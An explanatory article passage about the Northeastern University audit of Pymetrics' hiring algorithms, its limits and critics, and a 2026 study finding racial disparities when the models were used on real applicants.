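The auditors concluded that Pymetrics had passed, subject to a long list of exclusions. Before starting, they agreed not to question the company's choice of the four-fifths rule or the minimum bias ratio. Pymetrics' own guide also called for chi-squared and Fisher's exact tests, but the claim under audit was only that each model's ratio reached 0.8. In a bias group this large, a model can reach 0.8 and still show a statistically significant gap.

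They also agreed not to examine combinations of race and gender. Testing race and gender separately can miss large gaps. If equal numbers of white men, white women, Black men and Black women had pass rates of 60%, 40%, 40% and 60% respectively, men and women would both pass at 50%, as would white and Black people, so both minimum bias ratios would be a perfect 1.0. Yet white women and Black men would pass at two-thirds the rate of the others. Pymetrics had expressed interest in testing such combinations. According to Wilson and colleagues, the parties left them out because the regulators did not recognise them, and choosing a less accurate model to meet a standard outside the regulations could lead to a legal dispute.

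The audit did not test whether the games measure anything that matters for the job. Wilson told HR Brew that he did not feel qualified to judge this, saying "I'm not a cognitive scientist" (*What does an "audit" for bias in automated hiring tech really mean?*, 2022). Pymetrics had shown the auditors confidential results from its validation studies, and the auditors urged the company to publish them.

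The auditors also did not examine back-testing, in which Pymetrics repeated the adverse-impact tests on the people who had actually applied. This was a serious gap, because the pre-deployment result holds for applicants only if they resemble the bias group. Everyone in that group had chosen to disclose their demographics and had applied for jobs at Pymetrics' earlier clients. Pymetrics gave the auditors an internal study of about 40,000 applicants to four clients, which found no sign that willingness to disclose varied by group. The auditors found this reassuring but not conclusive, and saw back-testing as the remedy if applicants turned out to be different. Fortune (2026) reported that more than one in four applications from Black job seekers went to positions where Pymetrics' algorithm had produced racial disparities large enough to draw federal scrutiny.

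The audit's result covers only Pymetrics' standard process. Clients could ask Pymetrics to add or remove features, test different groups or replace the four-fifths rule, and the auditors made no claims about models built with those changes.

### Who paid, and what critics made of it

Pymetrics paid Northeastern University $104,465 for the audit, as a grant in three instalments, according to the contract the university published. The last instalment was due within 30 days of the project's end on 31 July 2020, and the report was due within 60 days. The auditors say they received all the money before they delivered their findings, so Pymetrics could not withhold payment over a bad result. The university had final editorial control, and Pymetrics could ask it to remove only proprietary information. In *Algorithm Audits*, Wilson also published the budget and a non-compete agreement that barred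 him from working for Pymetrics' competitors.

The auditors also tried to keep their methods secret from Pymetrics. They say the company knew only which product they would evaluate and that they might use synthetic data. But the published work plan disclosed to Pymetrics one of the main attacks, which used training samples that were 100% or 90% white men. The auditors' reading of the code did not depend on this secrecy.

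Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* judged the audit "much more thorough" than one commissioned by the video-interview company HireVue, in which the auditors reviewed documents but did not analyse the company's data or models. It praised the arrangements for independence but warned that auditors who depend on their clients for income have an incentive to please them. The Northeastern team had academic salaries, which reduces that concern but does not remove it. Brookings also objected that the auditors had not disclosed bias statistics for finished models. In fact, they plotted the minimum bias ratio for one, but not for the other six. The audit fell short of another of the article's recommendations, that auditors should generally not assume the company is acting in good faith. Wilson's team did assume it, and Pymetrics itself selected the notebooks, although a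 live demonstration of a model being built gave the team some assurance that the code was genuine.

Other critics focused on scope. MIT Technology Review's *Auditors Are Testing Hiring Algorithms for Bias, but There's No Easy Fix* (February 2021) warned that audits may overlook some kinds of bias and may not show whether a tool picks the best candidates. In *A Silicon Valley Love Triangle*, Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury (2021) cite the Pymetrics audit as a case where the developer's own concerns determined the scope of the inquiry. The contract supports their point, because it defines fairness as an impact ratio of at least 0.8. Pymetrics' chief executive, Frida Polli, had told Fortune (2019) that the four-fifths rule was a "minimum standard for avoiding bias".

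The contract also gave Pymetrics 30 days to start fixing any problems before the auditors published them, and the report would describe the fixes. Ryan Carrier, who runs the audit-standards group ForHumanity, told HR Brew that a real audit has "no feedback loop" to the company, and dismissed reports like this one as "a consulting gig". *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) presents the same audit as an example of accountability done well, partly because the company had a chance to correct its system. The auditors report no failure that Pymetrics had to fix, so Carrier's objection is weaker than it would be if they had certified a system fixed only for the audit. Kun acknowledges that the only sanction was the publication of the results.

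## How the tested models did in real use, and what researchers object to

In real use, Pymetrics' models passed racial groups at less equal rates than the company's pre-deployment tests would suggest. The evidence comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 4.2 million applications that the models scored between December 2018 and December 2022. About 3.4 million people submitted these applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Pymetrics supplied the records but could not veto the results. It could ask the researchers to remove confidential information, and it had the right to start fixing any problems and have the paper describe the fixes. The paper describes no fixes and contains no reply from Pymetrics or from Harver, which has owned Pymetrics since 2022.

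Each application had a score from 0 to 1. Bommasani and colleagues followed Pymetrics' practice in published research and counted scores above 0.5 as "recommend" and lower ones as "do not recommend". On average, the models recommended 58.2% of a position's applicants. The researchers tested each position separately, using only applicants who had reported their race, and left out positions with fewer than 30 of them. They counted a position as having an adverse impact on a group if the group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and a z-test comparing it with the group selected at the highest rate gave at least 1.96. Because the minimum of 30 covered all races together, a position could be included with only a few Black applicants, though so few would rarely produce a significant result.

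| Group | Pooled selection rate | Pooled impact ratio | Positions with adverse impact | After correction for multiple tests | Share of the group's applications going to the corrected set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 136 of 772 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 75 of 883 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 46 of 748 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
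| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 17 of 877 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

Every group comfortably passes the four-fifths rule when all positions are pooled, but many models fail it when each position is tested separately. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction for false alarms removed most of the results for Hispanic applicants, so the evidence of adverse impact on them is weak. For Black applicants, 82 of the 136 positions remained after the correction.

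If Black applicants to those 82 positions had passed at the rate of the most selected group, the models would have recommended 11,513 more of their 39,986 applications, or 29%. Where the top group passes at 60%, an average gap of 29 percentage points means a pass rate of 31% for Black applicants and an impact ratio of about 0.52.

Results varied by occupation. Before the correction, 15 of 48 computing and mathematical positions had an adverse impact on Black applicants, compared with 5 of 64 in sales. Gender gaps were rare. After the correction, 17 positions had an adverse impact on women and one on men. The researchers also compared combinations of race and gender, which the Northeastern audit had left out. They found adverse impact on Black women at 56 positions, which received 44% of all applications from Black women.

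### Pooled and separate results

In 2023, Pymetrics' researchers published an analysis of the models in use. For about 400,000 candidates for 60 jobs at 26 employers, they reported overall impact ratios of 0.93 for Black against White candidates, 0.97 for Hispanic against White and 0.98 for women against men. They argued that the models should be compared with the tests employers would otherwise use. Since the 1960s, psychologists have struggled to build tests that predict performance without large racial gaps, and many have concluded that it can't be done. The Pymetrics researchers argued that software can build hundreds of versions of an assessment and find one that predicts performance without such gaps.

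Bommasani and colleagues object that an overall ratio can hide large gaps in individual jobs. If a vendor recommended only men to be doctors and only women to be nurses, the two sexes could still have equal pass rates overall. The objection is sound, because the Uniform Guidelines assess each job separately and an employer needs to know whether its own model passes. But the 2026 study does not compare the models with conventional tests, on which Black applicants might have done worse.

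New York City's guidance on Local Law 144 lets a vendor give an auditor data from several employers, and the official example appears to pool all of it. A vendor with Pymetrics' results could therefore publish a pooled ratio of 0.90 for Black applicants even though one in ten tested positions fails the four-fifths rule.

The paper also gives an "aggregate" impact ratio of 0.839 for Black applicants, although the pooled pass rates of 52.5% and 58.3% give a ratio of 0.90. The lower figure is an average of the ratios at each position. Each ratio compares a group with the one that did best at that position, so it can't exceed 1 and offset a low ratio elsewhere. Suppose two positions each have 100 Black and 100 White applicants. At one, 40 Black and 60 White applicants pass, and at the other the numbers are reversed. Both groups have a pooled pass rate of 50%, which gives a ratio of 1, but each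 group's average ratio across the two positions is 0.83. For the same reason, White applicants average 0.962 even though their pooled rate is the highest.

The data have other limits. Only about 40% of applicants reported their race, so Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted the affected positions and applications. They probably did, but the ratios could also be too high or too low if people who disclose their race score differently from those who don't. Reducing the scores to two outcomes also ignores how some clients used them, for instance in five tiers. Only about 35% of applicants who gave a country were in the United States, so the Guidelines presumably did not cover some of the positions. The researchers had no data on job performance, so they could not tell whether a model with smaller disparities would have served an employer equally well. Their results therefore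 do not establish that any employer broke the law.

### How a model that passed can fail later

The records do not reveal why particular models failed, so any explanation is an inference from how Pymetrics built and tested them.

The most likely explanation is that the applicants differed from the bias group. Raghavan and Kim point out that a test dataset must resemble the applicants in everything that affects the predictions, including education and work history, and not only in racial mix. A model that passes in New York may fail in Atlanta, or in New York a few years later. Age could be one such difference. *What does it mean to 'solve' the problem of discrimination in hiring?* (Sánchez-Monedero, Dencik and Edwards, 2020) describes test results in Pymetrics' patent in which scores on some of the games varied with age. If the Black applicants for a job are older on average than the White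 applicants, and the model relies on those games, it can produce a racial gap that did not exist in the bias group.

Pymetrics also tested models repeatedly on the same bias group, which favoured those that passed partly by luck, but this probably contributed less. In a group of more than 10,000 people, a model with a true ratio of 0.78 can score 0.80 by luck, but one with a true ratio of 0.52 almost never will. In *Game based assessments of cognitive ability in recruitment*, a study of a different set of games, researchers avoided this problem by testing their scoring algorithm on 3,107 job applicants whose data they had not used to build it.

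Chance in small applicant pools may explain some of the 136 original failures, but few of the 82 that survived the correction. The correction is designed to keep false alarms to about 5% of flagged positions, or about four of the 82. Those 82 positions averaged nearly 490 applications from Black applicants, while the other tested positions averaged 166 at most. Gaps are easier to detect in large pools, so some positions with smaller pools may have had similar gaps that the test missed.

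A model that passes at one cutoff can fail at another, but that probably did not happen here. Pymetrics required its models to pass at the 50th percentile, and the researchers' cutoff of 0.5 seems to be the same point, since they describe the scores as percentiles. Employers that took only the "Highly Recommended" tier may well have had lower selection-rate ratios than the study found.

A mismatch between applicants and the bias group would have to be large to explain the average gap. If scores are normally distributed, pass rates of 60% and 48%, which just satisfy the four-fifths rule, mean the two groups' average scores are 0.3 standard deviations apart. With pass rates of 60% and 31%, they are 0.75 apart. Comparing each group with whichever did best at that position widens the gap somewhat. Some of the models may also never have passed the standard test, since clients could ask for a different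 rule and the production system did not stop a data scientist from uploading an untested model.

Back-testing should have caught gaps like these early. With pass rates of 60% and 31%, a z-test has an 80% chance of reaching significance with about 45 applicants from each group. An analyst can use the Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test, which Pymetrics included in audit-AI for checking differences over time, to combine results from small monthly batches of applicants. But back-testing requires demographic data, and employers decided whether Pymetrics could collect any. Only 772 of the 1,746 positions had enough data for the researchers to test the results for Black applicants. Bommasani and colleagues do not report whether Pymetrics back-tested the 82 positions or what it did about any gaps it found.

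### Repeated rejection of the same people

Several models can each pass the four-fifths rule and still reject the same people. Pymetrics kept a person's game results for 330 days and reused them for later applications, and 42 of its models served positions at more than one company. Bommasani and colleagues found that 10% of people who applied to four positions were recommended for none of them. The figure would have been about 3% if the decisions had been independent and each had the average rejection rate of 41.8%. Of the 522 people who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none.

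The researchers had Pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 models to see how they would have done elsewhere. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 models. Because nobody applies for 495 jobs, the researchers also simulated people applying to more positions, limited to those that shared applicants with the ones they had chosen. An applicant would need 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected for all of them below 0.1%, compared with ten if the models' decisions were independent.

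Any consistent test of lasting traits would produce some of this repetition, and the researchers could not tell whether the rejected applicants would have done the jobs well. For comparison, they used an experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large American companies, and they found no more repeated rejection than chance would produce. But the economists had designed those applications to be equally appealing, which removed a major reason for several employers to reject the same person, so the comparison does not show how much of the repetition comes from sharing a vendor. Audit-AI cannot detect repeated rejection because it compares groups on one model at a time and does not follow individuals across models.

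### A test used as a target

Courts compare selection rates to find out how a hiring practice affected real applicants. Raghavan and Kim argue that the same comparison is less trustworthy when a developer uses it as a goal, because the developer can meet the goal without making the model fairer to applicants. A company worried that its model selects too few people from one group can raise that group's measured pass rate by adding well-qualified members of the group to its test data. It can also test on a small dataset, where a gap is less likely to be statistically significant.

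Nothing in the Northeastern audit suggested that Pymetrics had done either, and the company's bias group was large. But Pymetrics chose who was in that group. The auditors' attacks altered the clients' top-performer data, so they did not test what a dishonest vendor could achieve by choosing a bias group to suit its models.

Raghavan and Kim also object that these tests ignore accuracy. A model that scores people at random will normally pass them all. Audit-AI receives only scores and group labels, so it cannot distinguish random scores from good predictions. Pymetrics partly addressed this by setting a minimum accuracy for each model, but that does not show whether a model is equally accurate for each group. Suppose a model selects 300 of 1,000 people from each of two groups, and 240 of those selected from the first group would do well in the job, but only 150 from the second. The impact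 ratio is a perfect 1.0, although the model is much better at picking good workers from the first group.

They would therefore add three measurements to an audit before deployment: the model's overall accuracy, its accuracy for each group, and whether people with the same score do equally well regardless of group. A developer can measure these because its training data include outcomes, such as how long past employees stayed. Once the model is in use, nobody can observe how rejected applicants would have performed. The method in *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, which adjusts for differences in risk between groups, has the same limitation because it needs outcomes to estimate that risk.

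Raghavan and Kim still want to keep selection-rate tests, and their reasons are a good defence of audit-AI. If managers have underrated Black employees for years, a model that reproduces their ratings will look accurate, but comparing selection rates will still reveal the gap. These tests also give developers a reason to look for alternative models. Models with nearly the same accuracy can differ greatly in how evenly they select from different groups, and a developer who checks only accuracy may never notice. Pymetrics searched over features to try to find models that selected more evenly with little loss of accuracy.

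### Whether the rule measures disparate impact

Watkins, McKenna and Chen argue in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) that computer scientists have treated one rule of thumb from employment law as the whole law. They call this "epistemic trespassing", meaning that experts in one field pass judgment in another where they lack competence. Calculating a ratio from whatever data the user supplies leaves out several steps that a court has to take. The court first has to decide which population is relevant, for example the applicants or everyone in the area who could have applied. It then has to choose a suitable statistical test and consider whether the employer had a good reason for the practice.

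They name audit-AI and count about 21,000 downloads by February 2022. They criticise its documentation for calling the 0.8 threshold a legal requirement and for extending the rule beyond employment without warning that other rules may apply there. Both criticisms are correct. An analyst who tests a mortgage model with audit-AI could easily conclude that a ratio of 0.81 satisfies lending law.

Audit-AI's calculation avoids a problem that Watkins and colleagues find in a common version of the metric, which compares a minority with the majority group. Suppose Asian, White and Black applicants pass at 50%, 40% and 36%, and most applicants are White. Comparing Black applicants with the majority gives a ratio of 0.90, while comparing them with the most successful group, as the Guidelines do, gives 0.72. Audit-AI divides the lowest rate by the highest, which is the correction they propose. It also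 includes the chi-squared and Fisher tests, which they list among the tests courts commonly use.

The researchers praise Microsoft's Fairlearn, a similar package, for not suggesting a threshold. But they also mention a data scientist who found none in Fairlearn, looked one up in IBM's toolkit and used 80%. Leaving out a threshold may not help much unless the documentation also explains what the threshold means.

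### An American threshold in Britain

Pymetrics also sold its assessments in countries where the four-fifths rule has no legal standing. Sánchez-Monedero and colleagues examined how Pymetrics and two other vendors would fit British law at the time. The Equality Act 2010 prohibits indirect discrimination, which resembles disparate impact, but neither the Act nor its code of practice sets a ratio. A tribunal compares the proportions of each group that a practice disadvantages and decides from the context whether a difference is significant. The employer can justify the practice as a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim, and the researchers doubt that anyone could write that judgement into software. They also argue that data-protection law may help applicants more than a bias test would, because it can give them a right to refuse a fully automated decision and to learn something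 about how the system works.

Their concern was realistic, since London was the most common city in the data that Bommasani and colleagues later analysed. Users in Britain should not apply the four-fifths threshold, but they can use the measurements. A British tribunal may want to know what proportion of each group a practice disadvantages, which can be calculated from audit-AI's input. The result depends on whether passes or rejections are counted. If 90% of one group and 80% of another pass, the ratio of pass rates is 0.89, but the second group's rejection rate is twice the first's.

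Sánchez-Monedero and colleagues explain the ratio incorrectly. They imagine 1,000 people hired from three groups, with 350 from group A, 320 from B and 330 from C, and divide 320 by 350 to get 0.91. The ratio should compare selection rates, but their example doesn't give the group sizes needed to calculate them. If 1,000 people from A and 2,000 from B had applied, the rates would be 35% and 16%, and the ratio would be 0.46. The mistake does not affect their legal argument.

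### Credit for openness

Kun presents the Northeastern audit as accountability done well and judges it by three requirements: outsiders must be able to demand information, discuss it with the company and impose a sanction. Kun notes, however, that the auditors reached their judgment without such a discussion. Kun's assessment relies on the 2021 paper that Pymetrics employees co-wrote, and it covers how the audit worked, not how the models later treated applicants. Kun also sees better future behaviour as the purpose of accountability. Two of the four years in the 2026 study came after the audit, but the study does not break down its results by year, so it does not show whether the models improved.

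Pymetrics deserves credit for allowing that study. Bommasani and colleagues call the company "a noteworthy exception" among vendors, and Sánchez-Monedero and colleagues had earlier welcomed the information that it and the other two vendors published. Few companies would give independent researchers four years of results without keeping the right to veto the findings. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their paper will discourage others from doing the same, or from collecting demographic data at all. They recommend that legislators consider requiring hiring vendors to give researchers access, as the European Union already does for very large online platforms.
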